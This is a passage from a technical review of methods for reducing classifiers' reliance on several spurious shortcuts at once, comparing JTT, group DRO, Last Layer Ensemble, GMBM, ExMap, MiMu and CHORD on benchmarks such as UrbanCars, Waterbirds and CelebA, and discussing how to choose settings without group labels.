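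Li and colleagues emphasise the carton gain, pointing out that repainting an image preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters and can even make them stand out more. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 12 points is six carton images. When they repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images, the stylised model had the smaller carton gain, at 40 points compared with 70. That set has only ten carton images, so this opposite result is no more reliable.

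The overall drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure, because a less accurate model has less to lose. But the watermark also removed a larger share of the ordinary model's correct answers (35%) than of the stylised model's (29%). It raised the average probability of "carton" across all images by 7.6 points in the ordinary model and 4.9 in the stylised one. Together, these figures don't support a confident claim that correcting texture strengthened the watermark shortcut.

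The trade-off was more consistent among the error-based methods, all four of which reduced the overall watermark drop and increased the background drop. JTT reduced the watermark drop by 11 points and increased the background drop by 1.2. But it's doubtful that JTT did this by identifying the watermark, because Mixup, which doesn't try to find shortcuts, also reduced the watermark drop, to 12.3.

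When Li and colleagues kept the network's representations fixed and retrained only the last layer, JTT did slightly worse than ordinary training on every measure. For example, the overall watermark drop rose from 25.4 to 26.4 points, and the background drop from 5.2 to 5.6. They count this as amplifying a shortcut, which is literally true, but JTT didn't reduce reliance on any shortcut, so the method failed rather than correcting one shortcut at the expense of another.

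### When several shortcuts do less harm

An earlier study gives a more favourable picture of Learning from Failure. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a set of digit images with seven spurious attributes, including the colours of the digit and the background, the digit's position, and the shapes around it. Each attribute matched the digit in 70% of training images and only by chance in the test images. The same study also tested the methods on CelebA, which has one spurious attribute:

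| Method | CelebA (average over groups) | Digits with seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| Upweighting by known groups | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |

The methods that use group labels helped on CelebA, but on the digits they did worse than ordinary training. With seven attributes of ten values each, there are millions of possible groups, so nearly all are empty or contain a single image. Balancing such groups gives enormous weight to a few unusual images. Learning from Failure, which needs no groups, gained 14.6 points.

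The correlations between the attributes and the digit may explain why the method worked despite several shortcuts. Only about 8% of the training images match the digit on all seven attributes, and a typical image conflicts with two of them. The images with the highest loss probably conflict with several attributes, so upweighting them would weaken several correlations at once. They resemble the UrbanCars images with two uncommon attributes, but in that dataset images with one uncommon attribute are 38 times as common as images with two. Average accuracy can still hide greater reliance on one of the seven attributes if reliance on the others falls by more.

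UrbanCars is also unfavourable because its two shortcuts are independent. Real cues often occur together, as cows and fields do in photographs. Suppose half of the images with an uncommon background also had an uncommon object, with each attribute still matching the class 95% of the time overall. Upweighting the uncommon backgrounds by 19 would then reduce the object's match from 95% to about 74%, so correcting the background shortcut would also remove much of the object shortcut. If uncommon backgrounds and uncommon objects never occurred together, the same upweighting would raise the object's match to 97%.

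In *MiMu*, a paper that mainly proposes a training method for transformers, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a strong shortcut and a weak one combine. They trained models on versions of ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, that showed the objects alone or with backgrounds, watermarks or both. They then tested the models on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. Models trained with backgrounds alone did worst, so the background was the strong shortcut. Models trained with watermarks alone did considerably better, and models trained with both usually fell in between.

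The linear model predicts this even though shortcuts add up in it. Suppose there are two classes, and the object has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the watermark 1.5. Test the model on typical objects with a random background and a random watermark. A model trained with only the background as a shortcut gets half the images right, because a misleading background outweighs the object. A model trained with only the watermark as a shortcut gets them all right. A model trained with both shortcuts gets 75% right, because it fails only when both mislead.

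Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing a shortcut without knowing which shortcut is strong may make a model rely more heavily on the strong one. In the example, removing the background raises accuracy from 75% to 100%, while removing the watermark lowers it to 50%. Worst-group accuracy would be zero before and after removing the watermark, so it would not show this drop.

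## Methods for several spurious attributes at once

JTT divides the training examples into errors and non-errors, and a single division of that kind can't describe two shortcuts. UrbanCars has two classes of car, two kinds of background and two kinds of object, which makes eight groups. Every further two-valued attribute doubles the number. More generally, *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) gives the number of groups in a clean division as

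$$|\mathcal{Y}|\times\prod_{i=1}^{k}|\mathcal{A}_i|$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ is the number of values that attribute $i$ can take.

The rarest groups run out of examples very quickly. The table below assumes 8,000 training images, two classes, and independent attributes that each match the class 95% of the time:

| Spurious attributes | Groups | Expected images with every attribute uncommon |
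|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.05 |

UrbanCars corresponds to the second row, and *GRIT* (2025) counts just 10 such images for each class of car.

### Why one upweight factor isn't enough

A new calculation shows where JTT's single factor falls short. Suppose the background matches the class in 95% of images and the object matches it in 90%, independently. To stop a model from guessing the class from the two attributes, the second round of training has to balance the following pairs of groups:

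- When both attributes point to the same class, they are right in 85.5% of all images and wrong in 0.5%. Images where both are uncommon therefore need 171 times the weight of images where both are common.
- When the attributes point to different classes, the background is right in 9.5% of all images and the object in 4.5%. Images where only the background is uncommon therefore need 2.1 times the weight of images where only the object is.

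The upweight factor can't be both 171 and 2.1. In the earlier UrbanCars calculation, upweighting the images with two uncommon attributes by a factor of 361 was enough only because the two attributes were equally strong, which makes the second ratio 1. An error set that contains only part of each group could come close to the right balance, as JTT's did on Waterbirds, but JTT has no mechanism for ensuring this.

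Using the initial model's errors and non-errors as the groups in group DRO has a related problem. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features* points out that if a group mixes several attribute values, group DRO raises the weight of the whole group, including examples that reinforce a spurious correlation.

Group DRO can handle a fairly large number of groups if every attribute is labeled and there is enough data. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. This created 64 groups, with an average of about 2,500 training images each. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the gender label alone and 37.8% for ordinary training. Group DRO failed on the seven-attribute digits, which had far more groups than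 images.

### If the types of shortcut are known

Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, also proposed a method called Last Layer Ensemble. An engineer has to know how many shortcuts there are and what they are, but doesn't need to label them in each training image. The method works as follows:

1. For each shortcut, choose an augmentation that alters it, such as swapping the background.
2. Train one shared network with several output layers. One output layer sees only unaltered images, and each of the others sees only images with one particular augmentation.
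3. Train a further output layer, the shift classifier, to recognise which augmentation an image has had.
4. At test time, combine the class scores, giving more weight to the output layers that match the predicted shift.

In symbols, the combined score is

$$z(x)=\sum_{d}\hat P(d\mid x)\,z_d(x)$$

where $z_d$ is the output layer for shift $d$ and $\hat P(d\mid x)$ comes from the shift classifier. Training the shift classifier could teach the shared network to encode the shortcuts, so Li and colleagues block its gradient from reaching that network.

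They use separate output layers because augmentations can interfere with one another, as style transfer may do by making watermarks stand out.

For UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble uses augmentations that swap backgrounds and objects between the two classes of car. Its background, object and combined gaps fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, all smaller than the gaps for JTT or for group DRO with labels for both attributes. On images where both attributes are uncommon, it classified about 91% correctly, against 75% for group DRO and 56% for JTT at one epoch. These results are strong, but the swaps nearly undo the step that added the shortcuts to the dataset.

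ImageNet is a harder test because its shortcuts arose naturally. Li and colleagues kept the network fixed and retrained only the output layers, with these results (smaller is better in every column after the first):

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark drop | Carton gain | Drop on stylised images | Drop on ImageNet-R | Background drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
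| JTT | 76.3% | 26.4 | 32 | 69.5 | 56.3 | 5.6 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Style augmentation | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| All three, one output layer | 76.0% | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

(ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.)

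Each augmentation alone slightly increased the model's reliance on at least one other shortcut. But training a single output layer on all three augmentations improved every measure over ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the list of shortcuts, though the separate output layers help further. The shift classifier also helps, because when Li and colleagues replaced it with a plain average of the output layers, the watermark drop rose to 17.8 points and the carton gain to 36.

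The texture results depend heavily on the test. The drop on stylised images shrank by 8.4 points, but the method also used style transfer to alter its training images. On ImageNet-R, which tests texture in other ways, the drop shrank by only 1.3 points, less than with style augmentation alone.

### If the list is incomplete or the edits are wrong

An engineer who knows about two shortcuts may have missed a third. In Alavi's linear model, missed shortcuts are harmless if the genuine evidence is stronger than all of them combined.

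Augmentations can also damage the evidence they are meant to preserve, for instance by painting over part of the car. Let $p$ be the share of images in which the genuine evidence is right, and let $R_U$ be the combined strength of the missed shortcuts. Alavi shows that the linear model classifies every group of typical examples correctly as long as the share of edits that reverse the genuine evidence stays below

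$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R_U)}{2p-1}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $p=0.98$ and one missed shortcut of 95%, the limit is about 3%. With nothing missed, it is 50%. An incomplete list therefore leaves little room for careless edits.

Alavi's method, PEEL, searches for shortcuts by testing candidate edits. It measures how much each edit changes the model's output compared with edits known to be irrelevant, then retrains the model on the edits that matter. Given a library of the exact edits for each benchmark, a version of PEEL picked the right ones and beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. Last Layer Ensemble's success on UrbanCars may also depend on exact edits.

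Li and colleagues restrict their method to known shortcuts partly because removing unknown ones is theoretically impossible without some prior assumption. The two sets of coloured digits used to test XRM illustrated this. Alavi makes the same argument for several shortcuts, because two causal models can produce the same training data but differ on every combination of misleading attributes. Methods for unknown attributes must therefore rely on an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

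### If every training image has attribute labels

*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) proposes GMBM, a method that needs a label for every spurious attribute in every training image. GMBM doesn't divide the data into groups, so each further attribute adds only one network instead of doubling the number of groups.

In the first stage, GMBM trains a separate encoder to predict each attribute, alongside the main network. Let $h$ be the main network's representation of an image and $b_j$ the encoder's representation for attribute $j$. The classifier receives their weighted sum,

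$$h'=h+\sum_j\alpha_j b_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(\cos(h,b_j))}{\sum_m\exp(\cos(h,b_m))}$$

so the encoder most similar to $h$ gets the most weight. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that this makes the network recognise the shortcuts and learn to discount them. A simpler explanation is that the encoders already supply the attributes, so the main network gains little from encoding them as well.

The second stage fine-tunes the classifier on $h$ alone. For each attribute, GMBM takes the part of $b_j$ perpendicular to $h$ and calls it $r_j$. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss $L$:

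$$0.01\sum_j\left(\nabla_h L\cdot r_j\right)^2$$

The penalty is small if moving $h$ slightly in an attribute's direction hardly changes the loss. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 only discourages dependence on the attributes, although Dwivedi and colleagues call the result provable invariance. The method doesn't need the encoders or the labels at test time.

They tested it on digits with a spurious digit colour and a spurious background colour. They also predicted gender in CelebA, where lipstick and heavy makeup are spurious, and in COCO photographs, where sports and kitchen objects are. BAdd was the strongest earlier method in most of their comparisons:

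| Test | Ordinary training | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, bias ratio 90% | 82.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Digits, bias ratio 95% | 57.9% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, bias ratio 99% | 25.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| CelebA images that conflict with the lipstick shortcut | 89.1% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| CelebA images that conflict with the makeup shortcut | 84.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| COCO images that conflict with the sports shortcut | 64.6% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
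| COCO images that conflict with the kitchen shortcut | 67.4% | 83.1% | 83.4% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but those over BAdd are mostly small. The paper does not compare its method with JTT or group DRO. The abstract claims better worst-group accuracy, but the tables report accuracy for each attribute separately on the photographs and a single average on the digits. None of these figures gives accuracy on only the images where both attributes mislead, the kind on which UrbanCars models did worst.

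Dwivedi and colleagues also introduce a measure called scaled bias amplification. For each attribute $m$ and label $g$, let $\Delta_{g,m}$ be the share of test images with attribute $m$ that the model assigns to $g$, minus the share that really belong to $g$. If $N_m$ is the number of test images with the attribute, the measure is

$$\mathrm{SBA}=\frac{1}{|G||M|}\sum_{g,m}\frac{|\Delta_{g,m}|}{\sqrt{N_m+\epsilon}}$$

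where $|G|$ and $|M|$ are the numbers of labels and attributes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

An older measure compares the model's test predictions with correlations in the training data, and is misleading if the test data lack those correlations. On the digits at 99%, GMBM scored 26.7 on this measure and ordinary training scored a better 14.5. The new measure reverses the order, with 0.32 for GMBM and 1.07 for ordinary training.

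The amplification score also has a weakness, because opposite errors cancel out. If a model labels ten men with lipstick as women and ten women with lipstick as men, $\Delta$ is zero. On CelebA, BAdd was more accurate than ordinary training on images that conflict with either shortcut, yet its amplification score was nearly four times as high (1.39 against 0.37). The formula as written also can't exceed 1 if every attribute occurs in the test set, so the published scores must use another scale. Accuracy on each combination of attributes would be easier to interpret.

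### Clustering explanation heatmaps

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, look for unknown shortcuts by examining which parts of an image a trained model uses. Their method needs class labels but no attribute labels:

1. Run the trained model on validation images and compute a heatmap for each one. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output score back through the network and assigns a share of it to each pixel.
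2. Cluster the heatmaps, letting a standard rule choose the number of clusters.
3. Combine each cluster with each class to form inferred groups.
4. Retrain the last layer with these groups balanced.

ExMap can find more than two clusters, so it isn't limited to a yes-or-no split. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on UrbanCars and on two versions with only one spurious attribute. They compared it with GEORGE, which clusters the network's internal representations instead of heatmaps. All the methods below except ordinary training retrain the last layer:

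| Source of groups | Worst-group accuracy, only background spurious | Worst-group accuracy, only object spurious | Background gap, both spurious | Object gap, both spurious | Combined gap, both spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.6% | 50.8% | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| GEORGE | 69.1% | 76.9% | 7.0 | 15.4 | 63.4 |
| ExMap | 71.4% | 79.2% | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |
| True group labels | 77.5% | 84.7% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |

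GEORGE was only about 2 points behind ExMap on data with one shortcut. With two shortcuts, GEORGE barely reduced the combined gap and slightly widened the object gap, while ExMap reduced all three gaps. Success with one shortcut therefore seems to be a poor predictor of success with two.

The comparison doesn't include JTT on UrbanCars or a control that retrains on the UrbanCars validation set without inferred groups. Li and colleagues built that set with no correlation between the class and the attributes, so retraining on it could reduce the gaps by itself. GEORGE's poor result suggests that this isn't the main explanation, but the control would settle the question.

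ExMap assumes that relying on a shortcut changes where the heatmap is bright. UrbanCars fits this assumption well because the car is in the centre and the object is to its right, but a colour or texture shortcut can occupy the same pixels as the genuine evidence. On coloured digits, ExMap's worst-group accuracy was 72.5%, only 0.8 points above GEORGE's.

### Spreading a transformer's attention

MiMu, from Zhao and colleagues, is a training method for transformers, networks that use attention weights to set how much each word or image patch counts. It assumes that shortcuts make a model overconfident and draw its attention to a few fixed places, and it does not infer groups.

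Zhao and colleagues first train a source model, adding to the usual loss a squared-error term that penalises confident mistakes. They then train a target model of the same design on the class labels and the source model's softened predictions. During training, they randomly mask 10% to 20% of the target model's attention positions to stop it from depending on one region. They also pull its remaining attention weights towards those of the source model. Finally, they adjust the target model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

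They tested MiMu on ImageNet-9 with a watermark for each class added to the training images:

| Method | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| JTT | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Source model only | 79.5% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| MiMu | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved accuracy under each shift, whereas JTT made almost no difference. Nearly all of MiMu's gain came from the source model, so the evidence for the masking and attention steps is weak. The MiMu paper doesn't compare the method with group DRO or report worst-group accuracy. Random backgrounds and watermarks will sometimes do little harm, so average accuracy can hide failures on the most misleading combinations.

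Average accuracy could mislead in a text experiment where the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing and the shortcut was the number of words they share. On PAWS, a test set designed to defeat this shortcut, MiMu raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered it on duplicates from 85.2% to 69.8%. Part of the gain may come from answering "duplicate" less often. Reweighting based on the known word-overlap shortcut did better overall, with 50.6% on non-duplicates and 89.2% on duplicates.

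### Agreement across feature spaces

A shortcut that is hard to see in one network's representations may be obvious in another's. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, build on this idea with a method called CHORD. It needs class labels and several pretrained networks, which they call views. For images, they use six networks, including CLIP and DINO, as well as the model they want to correct. CHORD works as follows:

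1. In each view, flag every example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own, as *Let Samples Speak* does.
2. Return to the representations of the model being corrected. For each view, find the midpoint between the averages of the flagged and unflagged examples in each class. Then learn to shrink individual features so that examples move towards their class's midpoint.
3. Keep an example as a minority candidate if the model's own representation had also placed it closer to another class, and the shrinking returns it to its recorded class.
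4. Give each candidate a weight based on how many views support it, balancing the classes within each view.
5. Retrain the classifier on equal numbers of candidates, drawn according to these weights, and examples that were close to their own class from the start.

CHORD's worst-group accuracies on the standard benchmarks were high:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
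| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The CivilComments figure is less impressive than it looks, because LaBonte and colleagues reached 80.4% just by retraining the last layer with balanced classes. The extra views seem to matter on CelebA, where accuracy was 84.3% with the original model's view alone and 75.3% when Li and colleagues replaced the six pretrained views with random splits.

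Each of these benchmarks tests one kind of spurious attribute. The evidence about several comes from CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 recordings of actors expressing six emotions. Li and colleagues trained one CHORD model without attribute labels and measured its worst-group accuracy under five definitions of the groups. They trained a separate group DRO model for each definition:

| Groups defined by emotion and | Ordinary training | CHORD | Group DRO for that attribute |
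|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Race (two values) | 61.5% | 69.6% | 57.9% |
| Age (two halves) | 62.5% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Age (four quarters) | 52.6% | 64.5% | 57.9% |
| Sex and race together | 59.5% | 64.9% | 56.7% |

CHORD improved on ordinary training in every row, but that doesn't mean it removed several shortcuts. Every group combines an attribute with an emotion, so better recognition of the hardest emotion could raise all five figures. Group DRO, which Li and colleagues didn't tune, often did worse than ordinary training, so it is hard to tell how much these attributes act as shortcuts. Li and colleagues claim only that CHORD is robust to several possible groupings, not that it recovers each bias separately.

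The CHORD paper doesn't include a test on UrbanCars, where the method's third step could be a problem. In a linear model with two equally strong shortcuts and the UrbanCars training proportions, an image with only one uncommon attribute stays closest to its own class, because the two shortcuts cancel out. CHORD could therefore give extra weight only to the 20 training images where both attributes are uncommon.

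### Beyond two planted attributes

The UrbanCars results for Last Layer Ensemble and ExMap, and the digit results for GMBM, come from data with two planted attributes that match the class equally often. In UrbanCars, the attributes are also independent. These experiments don't test a strong shortcut alongside a weak one, attributes that tend to occur together, or a third shortcut that nobody planted or listed. The ImageNet tests of Last Layer Ensemble cover three natural shortcuts but alter only one at a time.

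Last Layer Ensemble needs another augmentation and output layer for each additional shortcut, but none of its layers trains on images with several augmentations at once. With more shortcuts, ExMap might need a separate cluster for every combination, and some combinations would have almost no images.

Summary measures also become less informative, because an average gap of 15 points across two attributes could mean 15 for both, or zero for one and 30 for the other. *Sebra* (2025), which ranks training examples by how strongly they follow the shortcuts, reports the lowest average gap among the unsupervised methods it compares, but it doesn't always have the smallest gap for each attribute.

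Checking each attribute separately is more informative but still incomplete. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) does this for seven CelebA attributes, including age, makeup and beards. With two hair colours, that means 28 overlapping groups, whereas covering every combination would take 256, many of them too small to measure well. In a group with ten test images, one mistake changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that accuracy estimates become meaningless in very small groups, and that fairness audits in Europe may have to cover several thousand groups.

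## Choosing settings and noticing failure without group labels

An error set can fail without any visible sign. Measuring its precision and recall requires group labels, which JTT's users lack, and average accuracy depends very little on the smallest groups. On data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 62.5% to 86.7% would add only 0.3 points to the average.

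An engineer who relies on average accuracy can also choose the wrong settings. When JTT worked well, its average accuracy was 4 points below that of ordinary training on Waterbirds and almost 8 points below on CelebA. If the identification model has memorised the minority examples instead, the error set is nearly empty, so the second round is much like ordinary training and the average stays high. Other failures are obvious from the average. For example, heavy label noise reduced JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds to 10.7%.

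### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured the damage by choosing each method's settings either for average or for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. These were the resulting worst-group test accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
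| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise minority examples. JTT's final model performs well only when the identification model's training time falls within a limited range.

Newer methods often still need group labels at some stage. ProME, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, infers groups without training labels but uses validation data with group labels to repair the classifier and choose the final model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which require group labels.

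### How small the validation set can be

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on random fractions of the validation set:

| Validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The caption says the drop at one twentieth occurs on CelebA, but in the reported numbers it occurs on Waterbirds. The caption is probably wrong, because the accompanying text agrees with the numbers. The text says JTT still works with 119 Waterbirds images (a tenth of that set) and 993 CelebA images (a twentieth).

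One twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images. If 23% of them show waterbirds, as in training, and half of those birds are on land, the worst group has about seven images. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or 25 points for seven images and an accuracy of 87%. The CelebA sample would have contained only about eight blond men at the training proportions, so it's surprising that tuning worked at all.

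A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues searched a narrow range. They tried three combinations of learning rate and regularisation, and on Waterbirds they trained the identification model for 40, 50 or 60 epochs, which is where JTT works. They therefore used the validation set only to choose among settings that were already sensible. An engineer with a new dataset wouldn't know a suitable range in advance and would probably need more labels.

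Waterbirds also understates the work of collecting group labels, because half of the waterbirds in its validation set are on land. An engineer drawing a random sample with the training proportions would have to label about 12,000 images to get as many waterbirds on land as the full validation set contains.

### What group labels can catch

With good validation labels, an engineer can see that the error set is harmful and return to ordinary training by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

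That protection exists only if the search includes $\lambda=1$, which turns the upweighting off. The smallest factor Idrissi and colleagues tried was 4, so their search could not select ordinary training, even on CelebA, where ordinary training scored higher than JTT.

Group labels also reveal only the shortcuts they describe. Suppose a model for UrbanCars has switched entirely from using the background to using the second object, and an engineer checks it with background labels alone. On data with the training proportions, the object matches the car in 95% of images whatever the background, so every background group has an accuracy of 95%, even though accuracy on images with an uncommon object is zero. A validation set in which neither attribute predicts the class would expose the problem even without object labels, because the same model would score 50%. But building such a set requires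 knowing about both attributes.

No check can detect failure on a group that is missing from the data altogether. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, trained models to name the shape of a coloured object held by a robot arm. In one version, each shape appeared in only three of six colours in the training and validation sets. On a test set with all the combinations, ordinary training scored 47.7%, JTT 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%. A model that got every familiar combination right and every new one wrong would score about the same.

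The class labels must also be correct. With 10% of validation labels flipped, a perfect classifier can look worse than one with a reversed shortcut. GSR's trusted set needs clean labels for a similar reason.

### Class balancing as a baseline

An engineer without group labels can skip the error set and simply balance the classes. Idrissi and colleagues, whose comparison with JTT relied on group labels for choosing settings, also report what happens without them. The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over their four datasets, with the last column calculated from the drops they report:

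| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Sampling the classes equally often | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Discarding examples until the classes are equal | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group DRO (knows the training groups) | 80.5% | 65.6% |

When settings are chosen without group labels, JTT does worse than ordinary training, while equal sampling does about 5 points better than ordinary training. Equal sampling also adds no settings to tune, whereas JTT adds two, and it took 39 minutes per epoch compared with 74 for JTT. Discarding examples is a poor substitute for equal sampling, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can remove the few examples of the worst group.

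Equal sampling still needs some tuning. On CivilComments, its best and fifth-best settings differed by 15.7 points in worst-group accuracy, compared with 5.7 points for JTT.

The main limitation of class balancing is that it leaves the shortcut in the data. After balancing, 95% of waterbirds are still on water and 95% of landbirds are still on land. If the classes are already equal in size, as in MultiNLI and UrbanCars, balancing changes nothing. It is therefore a sensible default, but it can't replace an error set that identifies the minority group.

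### Selection by worst-class accuracy

Class labels can also help with model selection. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training, using many methods on six datasets. They measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point. The averages for the two kinds of dataset below are new calculations from their results:

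| Stop at the highest | Points lost, all six datasets | Four datasets with class imbalance | Two without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 20.8 | 3.5 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class the model gets wrong most often. Choosing settings by this measure is simple and works well, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does so when group labels are missing.

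The split by class imbalance suggests that most of the rule's advantage comes from datasets where a model can raise its overall accuracy by neglecting a rare class. The rule is much less sensitive to a shortcut within a class. For example, blond men are under 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so raising accuracy on them from 47.2% to 81.1% would improve accuracy on the blond class by only about 2 points.

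Even with a good selection rule, the error-based methods do little or no better than ordinary training. When Yang and colleagues selected models this way on all 12 of their datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for JTT and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Resampling the classes reached 64.3%, and retraining only the last layer with balanced classes reached 66.1%.

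### Selection with inferred groups

A more ambitious approach is to infer groups on the validation set and measure accuracy on those. Tsirigotis and colleagues do this with a deliberately limited classifier, which acts as a stand-in for the missing attribute labels:

1. Train a network on the training images without class labels, so that it learns general features. (For Waterbirds, they used a network pretrained on ImageNet.)
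2. Freeze it and train a linear classifier on top to predict the class. This proxy tends to rely on the shortcut.
3. Run the proxy on the validation set and sort the examples into cells by their recorded class and the class the proxy predicts.
4. Choose the settings and stopping point of the final model by its accuracy on these cells.

With $K$ classes, there are up to $K^2$ cells. If $S_{y,b}$ is the cell with recorded class $y$ and proxy prediction $b$, the score is

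$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\text{accuracy on }S_{y,b}$$

or, for tasks with few classes, the lowest accuracy on any cell.

The method uses the same proxy to train the final model. During training, it adds a term to the model's outputs based on how often each class occurs with the proxy's prediction, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn what the proxy already captures. The method reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group labels. This is about the same as JTT on Waterbirds and 5 points higher on CelebA, although JTT had group labels for the validation set.

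These results don't isolate the selection rule, because the training method also differs. The direct evidence comes from small photographs in ten classes, where 99% of the images in each class had that class's usual kind of corruption. Across many settings, the score's correlation with test accuracy was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89), compared with 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when the proxy was a network trained in the ordinary way. The intervals overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

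Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that an ordinary network may fit the whole training set and so no longer separate examples by the shortcut. The score then measures little more than accuracy on familiar data. This is the same problem as an empty JTT error set, because with two classes, the cells where the proxy is wrong are the proxy's errors on the validation data, divided by class.

The cells can therefore also fill with wrong labels. If a proxy uses only the shortcut, the minority is 5% of the data and 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 32% on the proxy's errors, because the other 68% would be mislabelled majority examples. Random guessing would score 50% in every cell, so the lowest-cell version of the rule would rank guessing above a perfect classifier. The averaged version would still rank the perfect classifier higher, at about 66% against 50% for guessing.

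*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) presents a more recent method that infers the groups from the model being evaluated. Training runs in several iterations and stops when accuracy on the worst inferred group falls below its best value by more than the margin of error given above. On CelebA, this estimated accuracy fell from 70.2% in the second iteration to 65.7% in the third. On one digit dataset, the estimate ranked models less reliably, but the selected model still had a worst-group test accuracy of 93.7%.

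Two other papers suggest that some methods depend less on validation labels than JTT does. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) found that, without these labels, many methods that infer groups did worse on CelebA than ordinary training, but its own method stayed well ahead even when selected by average accuracy. In preliminary results on bird photographs, the method in *Just Mix Once* (2022), also selected by average accuracy, did only about 5% worse than a fully tuned JTT.

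Checking a model against inferred groups is still somewhat circular. If the same mistake affects both the training weights and the validation groups, a model that fails on the real minority will pass the selection rule.

### Inspecting the error set

Some checks on the error set need no group labels. The cheapest are its size and its mix of classes. For JTT's published error sets, these work out as follows:

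| Dataset | Error set as a share of the training data | Most over-represented class | Its share of the training data | Its share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.5% | waterbirds | 23% | 72% |
| CelebA | 9% | blond | 15% | 85% |
| CivilComments | 11% | toxic | 11% | 96% |
| MultiNLI | 30% | contradiction | 33% | 39% |

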